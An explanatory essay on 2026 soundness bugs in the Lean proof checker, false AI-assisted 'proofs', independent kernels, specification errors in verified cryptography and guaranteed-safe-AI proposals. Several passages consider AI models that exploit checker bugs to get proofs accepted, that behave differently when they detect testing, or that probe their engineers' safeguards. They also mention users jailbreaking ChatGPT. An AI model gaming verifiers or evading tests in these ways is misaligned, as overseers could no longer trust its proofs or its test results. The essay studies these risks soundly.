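A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept something false, and one accepted falsehood is enough to prove everything. Suppose Lean accepts a proof that 0 = 1. It follows that either 0 = 1 or a certain program is secure. But Lean can also prove that 0 and 1 are different, so the program must be secure. The same argument works for any other statement. People who look for soundness bugs usually try to get the kernel to accept a proof of False, a Lean statement that should have no proof.

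A soundness bug casts doubt on a proof the kernel has already accepted only if that proof depends on the bug, whether by accident or by design.

### The case for human readers

In 1979, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal checking could not replace human scrutiny. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result in their own work, which brings mistakes to light. In their view, a formal proof that a program is correct never goes through this process, because it is long and dull and nobody will read it for pleasure or build on it.

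The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because believing a result this way is different from having studied it and become convinced (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026).

Defenders of formal proof can reply that people only need to scrutinize the kernel, a small program that every proof depends on. Readers can then focus on one program instead of spreading their effort over thousands of proofs. That helps only if people have examined the kernel well. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel, while Rocq had them periodically. But Lean 4, the current version, is an almost complete rewrite. And as with OpenBSD, the lack of reported faults could mean either that the kernel was sound or that few people had tried to break it.

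### What AI found in the checkers

In March 2026, Stérin's *In search of falsehood* described an attempt to break several proof checkers with Claude Opus 4.6. With about 72 hours of computing and some tips from experts, the model produced seven proofs of False in Rocq. It produced none in Lean's official kernel, but two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, both alternative kernels for Lean. The tips helped more with some systems than with others, so these counts are poor evidence about which system is safest.

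They were also poor evidence that Lean's kernel was sound. Between July 22 and August 21, the Lean project released fixes for eight soundness faults in the kernel and the code around it. AI models helped find all eight, and at least some of the faults were presumably already there in March.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker needs a metaprogram, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file. Metaprograms normally help build proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that a malicious one running in the same process as the kernel already has cruder ways to cheat. Lean's developers therefore recommend checking a stranger's proof with a tool called comparator. It runs the untrusted file in an isolated environment, exports the proof as plain data, and has a kernel check that data against a statement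 the user trusts. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but the second bug did.

#### The false disproof of Collatz

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof.

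Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Programmers often define a type partly in terms of itself. For example, a tree can be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles such a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. A parameter that none of the type's fields uses disappears during this conversion, so the kernel never checks it. An attacker can supply a meaningless expression for that parameter and use it to derive a contradiction. Lean's front end does check the expression, so the exploit used a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel.

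Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one. When an expression extracted one field from a larger value, nanoda didn't verify that the value was of the type named in the expression. The bogus proof put a mismatched expression of this kind in the spot that Lean's kernel skipped. Lean's kernel therefore never checked the expression, and nanoda checked it but accepted it.

Nanoda's developer had fixed that fault about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only someone with an outdated copy would have seen both checkers agree. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at the same time because models had just become good enough to find them.

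Kumar probably didn't expect anyone to believe the result for long. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post by two people who work with formal methods, Kumar used the result to publicize a company that relies on a different proof checker, Candle, which Kumar co-wrote.

#### Three more proofs of False

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with the company's internal models and reported further faults. The three most instructive were fixed on August 21, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them together.

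One came from an attempt to avoid repeating work. The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equivalent. Its test never matches expressions that aren't equivalent, but it sometimes fails to match ones that are. It can therefore match A with B, and B with C, but fail to match A with C. The kernel grouped expressions that had matched, so once it had matched A with B and B with C, it would also match A with C. This result was correct, but it depended on what the kernel had checked before, and a carefully ordered input could exploit the change to make the kernel generate an inconsistent rule for reasoning about a type. As in OpenBSD, each part of the code looks harmless when read alone.

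Another bug involved the distinction between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let users freely extract data from a proof. One proof that an odd number exists might contain the number 3 and another the number 5, and since Lean counts the two proofs as equal, extracting the numbers would show that 3 = 5. To prevent this, the kernel checked whether a value was a proof by simplifying the value's type and looking at the result. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel should have rejected the input, but it treated the value as something other than a proof and allowed the extraction. The developers had to fix this twice because another file contained a copy of the faulty check.

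The last fault was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for running programs, rather than in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. The counter had 32 bits, so it returned to zero once it ran out of values. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could force the counter back to zero, make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already freed, and use the resulting corruption to produce a proof of False.

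#### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Soon afterwards, the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a way to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Its write-up, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that the flaw was outside the kernel. Lean lets users settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel work through it. In one text-handling function, the compiled code disagreed with the logical definition. For a one-byte piece of text at an enormously distant position, the definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

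Lean displayed the check marks of a successful proof, but the proof relied on an extra assumption that the compiler could be trusted. The check marks did not show this assumption, though a standard command that lists a proof's assumptions would have shown it.

Lean's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a verification result to be reliable. It includes the compiler, the runtime, and the library that Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that older versions of that library have bugs that can make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases, and that the official Linux downloads had been using one of those versions. Because the bugs are in the library, reading every line of the kernel would not have revealed the problem.

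### Does a second kernel help?

In March, before that summer's Lean bugs were found, de Moura argued in the essay *Who Watches the Provers?* that a false proof would have to pass every independent kernel that anyone ran on it, and that at least one kernel had caught each past bug. The later cases are a fair test of this argument.

| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
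| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | Fooled | Outdated version fooled by a separate bug | Has the same fault |
| Selsam's earlier finds | Had the faults | Caught them all | Not reported |
| Grouping of matched expressions | Fooled | Caught it | Not reported |
| Proofs mistaken for data | Fooled | Fooled | Probably unaffected |
| Reference counter | Fooled | Unaffected | Not reported |

Nanoda did well on most of these. On July 30, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura's account of Selsam's earlier finds described several, although the bug hunters already knew about the faults when nanoda caught them. These cases are weaker evidence for independent checking than one in which two kernels disagree about somebody's theorem and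 the disagreement leads to the bug's discovery.

The proofs mistaken for data are a more serious problem for the argument. Two separately written programs made the same mistake, so both would have accepted a false statement. This is a common-mode error, a mistake that several checkers make because of a shared cause. The release notes don't identify the cause here, but lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developer copied the official kernel's faulty method for handling these types.

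The Collatz exploit exposes a different weakness, because it didn't depend on the kernels sharing a mistake. Independent kernels protect best against accidents. If two kernels each miss an honest mistake once in a million times, independently of each other, both will miss it only once in a trillion times. But if each kernel has a fault that a proof can exploit, an attacker can look for those faults separately and exploit them all in one proof. Suppose that each of five kernels has a usable fault half of the time, independently of the others, and that the faults can always be combined. An attacker would then succeed one time in 32, far more often than multiplying tiny accident rates would suggest.

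Faults can't always be combined, though. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) attributes the Collatz combination to a bug that made Lean's kernel completely ignore one spot in the proof. The attacker could therefore fill it with whatever would get past nanoda. If both kernels had checked that spot, the same expression would have had to get past both.

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs in two programs. That is true of the current version of nanoda, but the mid-July versions of the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda would probably all have accepted the disproof. The March argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. An extra kernel makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how different its code is from that of the other kernels and how recently the user updated it.

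### Fewer features or more checkers?

Paulson, who develops Isabelle, attributes the trouble to how much Lean's kernel has to do. Lean's developers built nested types into it. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, the kernel contains only a few basic principles, and programmers construct such types from these outside the kernel. The construction is laborious, but a mistake in it can't make the kernel accept a contradiction. Paulson also objects to storing proofs for a second checker. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down, then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

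The bugs support the first half of this. The Collatz fault was in the code for nested types, and Paulson adds that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from other complicated features in its kernel. He does not claim that small kernels are perfect, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. For users who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a version of HOL Light that its developers have proved correct. But most of the mathematics AI systems have recently formalized is in Lean, and moving it would be a large project.

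Lean's developers have instead added checkers. In October, De Moura (2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*) announced that Lean comes with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command that runs them all. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude models wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent. "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts is true in a certain mathematical model, assuming the underlying set theory has no contradictions. Such a proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz exploit.

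A correctness proof for con-leche doesn't rule out faults in the compiler and runtime that turn its code into a working program. To address these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A runtime fault in Lean is unlikely to also exist in Rust, so a user who runs both versions is better protected.

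The case for trusting con-leche is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If that proof happened to rely on another kernel bug, it would be worthless. This seems unlikely for a proof written under supervision, and checking it with other kernels would make it even less likely. But con-leche's credibility still depends partly on the program it is supposed to back up.

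### How much damage did the bugs do?

De Moura's Lean team had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after Gopinathan's report. They fixed the memory fault behind the Fermat "proof" in about three hours, although the disagreement between the compiled code and its definition took five days to fix. These times measure how well the team handles a report, but not how long each fault had been available to someone who chose not to report it.

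More reassuringly, the bugs do not seem to have invalidated any real mathematics. Selsam's three proofs of False all needed deliberately constructed input, and Lean's developers say the bugs do not matter to someone who only checks their own work. None of the accounts of these bugs mentions a theorem that people had accepted in good faith and then had to give up.

That reassurance is weaker for AI-written proofs. An honest mathematician has no reason to look for a kernel bug, and will probably notice that something is wrong if they hit one. A model under pressure to get a proof accepted may try anything that works, including a kernel bug. De Moura expects more of these exploits, writing that "this is going to keep happening" because AI is so good at exploiting kernels (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

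When someone finds a fault in a proof assistant's kernel, users can install the repaired version and recheck everything the old one passed. Con-leche, for example, checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. By contrast, a company that loses confidence in the people who reviewed its safety cases would have to pay others to read them all again.

This advantage shrinks as proofs grow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took roughly 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and says that the current method of running external kernels doesn't scale to projects that large. The largest AI-written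 proofs, which nobody can read in full, are therefore the hardest to check with a second kernel.

Machine-checked proofs can be hard to check even once. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean expert recounts examining Anthropic's Fermat proof at the company's request. The expert's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. This gave the result support beyond Anthropic's word, though the check still relied on Anthropic's machine.

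### Would anyone notice a false proof?

The Collatz disproof attracted attention because it was sensational. Reviewers soon found the trick, and one of them reduced it to a few lines within three days. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described a similar process, but here the reviewers were looking for a fault in the checker as well as in the proof.

Max and Thomas, who wrote *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether human review will keep catching flawed proofs quickly. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and the flaw still takes 48 hours or more to be found. Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating. Max thinks that AI companies will train models to get proofs past Lean, that such training tends to produce models that cheat, and that the tricks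 will become too subtle for a quick human review.

Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean, expects people to catch exploits of kernel bugs. Any such exploit has to pass through the exported proof, which is plain data that can't run code or interfere with an inspection. Experts can load the proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways, and a trick will often look odd in at least one of them. In the Collatz exploit, for example, writing out the faulty definition as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. Thomas worries more about a trick hidden in an enormous proof, since an AI can easily write 100 million lines.

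The terms of the bet require experts to be interested in the proof. A false proof that a component of an AI system behaves safely would reach a conclusion that its developer and most readers already expected, so few people would have a reason to spend three days trying to break it.

### Proofs that no computer has checked

The alternative to a machine-checked proof is usually a proof that people have read, or one that nobody has checked yet. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, and it later withdrew three of them because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. A kernel catches this kind of error because it checks every step of the calculation and rejects any step in which a plus has become a minus.

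The three withdrawals are only weak evidence that checked proofs contain fewer such errors. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. If errors were unrelated to whether a paper had code, three papers with independent errors would all lack it with probability 0.55³, or about one in six. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a single sign error led to all three withdrawals. OpenAI may also have had more trouble producing code for papers that contained mistakes, or for subjects that Lean's libraries cover poorly. The main reason to expect fewer such errors in checked proofs is how the kernel works, and the bugs of 2026 do little to weaken that reason, because none of them lets an ordinary algebra mistake through.

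A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. A sound kernel can also correctly approve a statement that doesn't mean what readers think it means. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that passed six kernel checks.

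## Does a proved specification say what its authors meant?

Suppose a programmer wants a machine-checked proof that a program sorts lists of numbers, and the formal specification requires only that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. Even a proof checker with no soundness bugs would accept a proof that the program meets the specification, although the program does not sort anything.

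The programmer forgot to say that the output must contain the numbers from the input. For an input list L and an output list S, the repaired specification has two conditions:

- S[i] ≤ S[i+1] for every position i except the last.
- Every number occurs exactly as many times in S as in L.

The empty list now passes only if the input was empty too. There is only one way to write a given collection of numbers in ascending order, so a program that meets both conditions always returns the right list.

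Small changes in wording would again let a wrong program pass. If the second condition only required every number in L to appear somewhere in S, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The full version is also too weak for a shop that sorts customer records by surname and wants older accounts first when surnames match, because it lets two customers named Smith come out in either order. Neither condition limits running time, so a program that took a century to finish would pass.

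The gap was easy to find because everyone knows what a sorted list looks like. People who specify a cryptographic library or an AI system often have no such picture to compare the specification with.

### What a proof assumes about the machine

A program with a valid proof can fail because its specification permits the wrong behavior. It can also fail because the hardware, compiler or runtime doesn't work as the proof assumes, or because the fault is in code the proof doesn't cover.

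The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proof cannot, even in principle, guarantee what a program will do when it runs, because no proof can rule out a failure of the machine. People can prove things about an algorithm, as they do about triangles, because it is a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process. Applying the proof to that process requires premises such as "after an add instruction, this part of the processor holds the sum". Although this premise is true by definition for an imaginary machine, for a real chip it is an empirical claim, which tests can support but logic can't establish.

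Many computer scientists objected angrily, some on the grounds that nobody in the field believed otherwise. Fetzer's logic is hard to fault, but it applies equally to the mathematics engineers use for bridges. The practical questions are how often real machines depart from the model and how much of the machine the model describes.

Recent models describe much of the hardware. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Their model of the computer includes interrupts, memory address translation and power failures. A bug in how xv6 handles any of these would block the proof. But the proof does not cover a chip with a manufacturing defect, or one whose design differs from the published description.

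### Testing a verified program

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and verified it in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format.

Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug in Lean, had a Claude agent look for faults in the program (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

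One bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If a file's stated size is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number the machine can represent here, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a vastly larger amount into them. A malicious ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger this bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. The proofs about lean-zip did not cover the runtime but assumed that it worked.

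The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. It tried to allocate as much memory as the size stated in the file, without checking that size, so a tiny file could crash the program. The standard unzip tool avoids this by first comparing the stated size with the actual size of the file.

This is good evidence about where faults remain in a verified program, but weaker evidence that the theorems removed the others. Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs with no proofs, and the unverified archive code had no memory corruption of its own. Fuzzing for crashes would also miss errors that produce the wrong file without a crash, so the proof is the main evidence that the program is free of them.

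### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen, a company that specializes in verified cryptography, develops a library called libcrux, which it claimed offered "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (February 2026) disputed that claim. Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, had found several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. In one, a 32-bit counter returned to zero after reaching its maximum, so the program reused a number that the encryption method requires to be new for each message. This reuse could let an attacker forge messages.

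Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan discussed two of the bugs and pointed out that both were in code the proofs did not cover. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and that Cryspen would be very interested to hear of one.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, reports three bugs in response. All concern ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The first is a rounding error in the specification. A program can divide by N and round to the nearest whole number by adding half of N, dividing, and dropping the remainder. ML-KEM compresses numbers by dividing by 3,329, so the specification correctly adds 1,664 there. Decompression divides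 by 2^d, where d is the number of bits in the compressed number, so the specification should add 2^(d−1), but it adds 1,664 again. With d = 4, the number 1 should decompress to (3,329 + 8)/16, which rounds down to 208, but the specification gives 312.

The critics slightly overstated this error. They wrote that the wrong formula disagrees with the official standard on every input for each of the five values of d they list. That is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero. Anyone can confirm the error with a pocket calculator.

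The second bug is a missing step in the encryption specification. ML-KEM uses two representations of the same data, similar to describing a sound by its waveform or its frequencies. The specification adds data in one representation to data in the other without converting it first. The third bug is a false lemma, a claim used as a step in a larger proof. According to the lemma, certain 12-bit numbers, which can range from 0 to 4,095, are all 0 or 1.

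In the first two cases, the program was right and the specification was wrong. Trying to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the error, but the build settings made the checker accept the relevant proofs without checking them. The false lemma survived for the same reason, even though the project's documentation listed its module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification before developers merge it, but Symbolic Software found no automated process in the repository that ever turned on the full check for that module.

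The libcrux bugs therefore illustrate the danger of not running the proofs more than the danger of proving the wrong specification. HACL\*, an older verified library that Bhargavan also worked on, is a better example of the second danger. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications they were verifying the code against, and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to particular machines. Those lines are a very small part of the library, which has about 135,000 lines of generated code.

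The final tally gives both sides some support. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the paper behind the criticism, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in specifications or proofs. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen across six projects. Bhargavan's claim holds if a bug means that verified code computes the wrong result, since the code in the three ML-KEM cases computes the right one. But a customer who read "formally verified" in the documentation would have believed that a computer had checked proofs it had skipped.

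Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but says Amazon handles them better by documenting what the proofs cover and running them automatically. Both practices take little work compared with writing the proofs.

### What 123 verified libraries guarantee

Proofs about software used to take experts years, which limited how many programs anyone could verify. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a verification company.

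The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that each pass an input to part of a library. A fuzzer tries millions of inputs, whereas the proof covers every input up to a set size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). They cover 239 such programs, compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory under a mathematical model of Linux.

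Within those limits, such a proof is much stronger than testing. For a video decoder, it would cover even a frame like the one that triggers the FFmpeg flaw, as long as the file was under 64 megabytes.

But apart from the assertions, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the output is right. A decoder that ignored every file and exited normally would meet the specification, just as the empty list met the first specification for sorting. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, or the code compiled for the Intel and Arm processors in most laptops and phones. Claude patched some of the libraries before proving anything about them, so those proofs don't apply to the unpatched versions that users may already have installed.

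Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose more ambitious properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, they proved that Signal's actual machine code has several of the security properties its users want, such as keeping old messages secret if someone later steals a key. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean's kernel checked against specifications that people had approved. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which readers have to trust or examine. That is about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still as long as a substantial program.

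The more proofs AI writes, the more lines of specification people will have to read. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that readers used to assume a "formally verified" program had been proved to do something worthwhile, because few such programs existed and specialists studied them closely. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software by perhaps a thousand, far more than those specialists can study. He therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved.

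### Can AI write the specification?

Most requests for software begin as a paragraph of ordinary language, which someone has to turn into a specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that this step has become the bottleneck now that AI writes the proofs. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the best experiment so far supports it.

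*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) started with 500 real bug reports from Python projects. For each one, AI models wrote a formal specification of the correct behavior, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. One report was about a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. Its specification requires the frame around the plot to contain every point, and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a frame a thousand times too large would pass.

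Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject the original buggy code. They also took a correct program, changed one operator at a time, and required the specification to reject nearly all of the altered versions. Finally, they had AI auditors try to write a wrong program that the specification would accept, just as the first specification for sorting accepts a program that always returns an empty list. The verifier independently checks whether the program meets the specification, but someone still has to know that the program is wrong. Here, the auditors could compare it with the fix that the project's developers had adopted.

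The researchers then gave the bug reports to Claude Opus 4.8 and counted how many it resolved, using the projects' own tests.

| What the model received | Bug reports resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Across three verification tools, giving the model a correct specification helped a lot, and only part of the benefit came from showing it where to make the change. When the model had to write the specification itself, the verifier made almost no difference. The model could nearly always prove that its program met its own specification, but such a proof was little evidence that the program was right.

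Passing the tests did not guarantee a correct fix either. After AI auditors searched for inputs on which the model's fixes behaved differently from the official ones, the share of bug reports with an acceptable fix fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Nearly a third of the fixes that had passed every test were rejected. (Ma and colleagues say about a quarter, but their figure, 26.8%, is a share of all 500 reports.) Some of the rejected fixes may have been reasonable, since programmers can read a vague bug report differently.

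In a separate test, the model wrote only specifications, and a panel of three AI auditors examined them. On average, 56% passed. Fewer than 4% failed because they allowed a wrong version of a function they described. The most common failure, in about 42% of cases, was omitting part of what the bug report required. For example, a fix may need changes in three functions, but the specification describes only two. Every proof about those two can then be correct even if the third function is wrong.

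This may explain why models do so much better on small problems, since there is little to forget when a problem has only one function. According to a summary on ScienceToStartup, another team found in May that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark, whose tasks are short and self-contained. Under a stricter measure that compared the specifications with reference versions, 81.3% passed.

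Ma and colleagues call their AI auditors' verdicts evidence rather than proof. The same caution applies to the benchmark's own specifications, because AI auditors decided which ones to admit and people inspected only some of them. Nobody can prove that a formal statement matches an intention that exists only in ordinary language. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work in formalizing a cryptography paper with Claude went into the definitions and statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds.

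### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

The programs discussed so far consist of instructions that people can read. A neural network consists mostly of numbers set by training, but it is still a mathematical function, so researchers can prove things about it.

For example, a tiny network might label a two-pixel image "cat" or "dog". Its score for "cat" is the brightness of the first pixel minus that of the second, or zero if the result is negative. Its score for "dog" is the reverse. If the brightnesses are 0.8 and 0.3, "cat" scores 0.5 and "dog" scores 0. If each pixel then changes by up to 0.1, the difference between them changes by at most 0.2, so "cat" scores at least 0.3 and "dog" still scores 0. The label therefore stays the same for all of the infinitely many images within that range, which testing individual images could not establish.

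Larger networks need more elaborate versions of this calculation. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced a method called Reluplex and used it to prove properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units like the two above. Each unit can be either active or zero, so there are up to 2^300 combinations. Reluplex rules out most of them without checking each one. In 2024, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues showed how to prove a minimum accuracy for very small language-model-style networks that pick the largest of several numbers. They used their understanding of how the networks worked to shorten the proofs.

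A neural network can also meet its specification without doing what was intended. A network that labels every image "cat" passes any test of stability because its answer never changes. Proving that the labels are right would require a formal definition of which images show a cat.

For AI systems that talk to people, the property that matters most is something like "does not cause serious harm", and each part of that phrase is hard to define. By the simplest test of causation, something causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If a poisoner gets the same recipe from a chatbot and a library book, then by this test neither caused the death, because the poisoner would still have had the other. Philosophers and computer scientists have better definitions for such cases, but these require a model of the relevant events and how they affect one another, and the verdict can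 depend on what the modeler includes.

Defining harm also requires comparing an action with its alternatives. A drug that cures thousands of people and injures one has harmed that person, but withholding it would have harmed many more. Nearly every useful answer slightly raises the probability of some disaster. A specification that allowed no increase would forbid almost everything, so people would have to agree on a numerical limit.

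Narrower statements are much easier. "This program never sends data to an address outside this list" has an exact meaning, and engineers could prove it about the ordinary software that connects an AI model to the internet, whatever the model does. But a model can still do damage through an address on the list.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose extending this kind of proof to the effects an AI system has on the world. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or at least that its probability of failing to is below some limit.

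For example, an AI system might control the inlet of a tank that holds 100 liters. According to the world model, the inlet adds at most 5 liters a minute and nothing else adds water. The specification requires that the level never exceed 100 liters. Engineers add a simple device that checks the level every minute and, if it is above 95 liters, keeps the inlet shut for the next minute. A level of 95 or lower can reach at most 100 by the next check, and a higher level can't rise because the inlet is shut. A tank that starts below 100 liters will therefore never overflow, however the AI behaves, and nobody has to prove anything about the AI's neural network.

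If the tank has no lid and it rains, the water can overflow. The proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong. Fetzer made the same argument about the processor rather than the weather.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because testing can't provide them. Months of testing didn't stop users from getting past ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the current state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. The comparison is encouraging, but unlike a bridge, an AI system under pressure to complete a task might look for weaknesses in its engineers' calculations.

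The main objection concerns the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues require to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution by including outcomes that may never happen. A cautious engineer can allow for the heaviest rain on record when modeling the tank, but a chatbot's world model has to describe what people will do after reading its answers. A cautious model would allow for almost any reaction, and then no answer would be provably safe. Only a chatbot that never answers would be certain to pass, and it would be as useless as the program that always returns an empty list. To permit more, the modelers would have to rule out some human reactions with only ordinary evidence for doing so.

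Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that every safety argument rests on assumptions about the world, and that stating them in a formal model at least lets others challenge them. Engineers can also begin with tasks in settings as simple as a water tank, though that leaves out general-purpose chatbots.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction. This direction covers turning parts of what a network has learned into verified code, building systems from small verified components, and developing world models. The paper notes that sound mathematical descriptions of the physical world "remain challenging to construct".

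Since then, AI has mainly improved the verifier. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries have the same three components as the water tank example, with a description of the processor as the world model. These proofs are possible because chip designers publish exact rules for how their processors should behave, but nobody has comparable rules for how people respond to advice.

### What better bug-finding can fix

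AI search works well on faults in the runtime and in code that the proofs don't cover. Claude found both of lean-zip's faults in under a day, and a crash confirmed each one. AI could also look for proofs that a project's build settings skip, and for specifications that contradict a published standard, as happened with the ML-KEM rounding error. When a specification contradicts the standard, the standard is the correct version.

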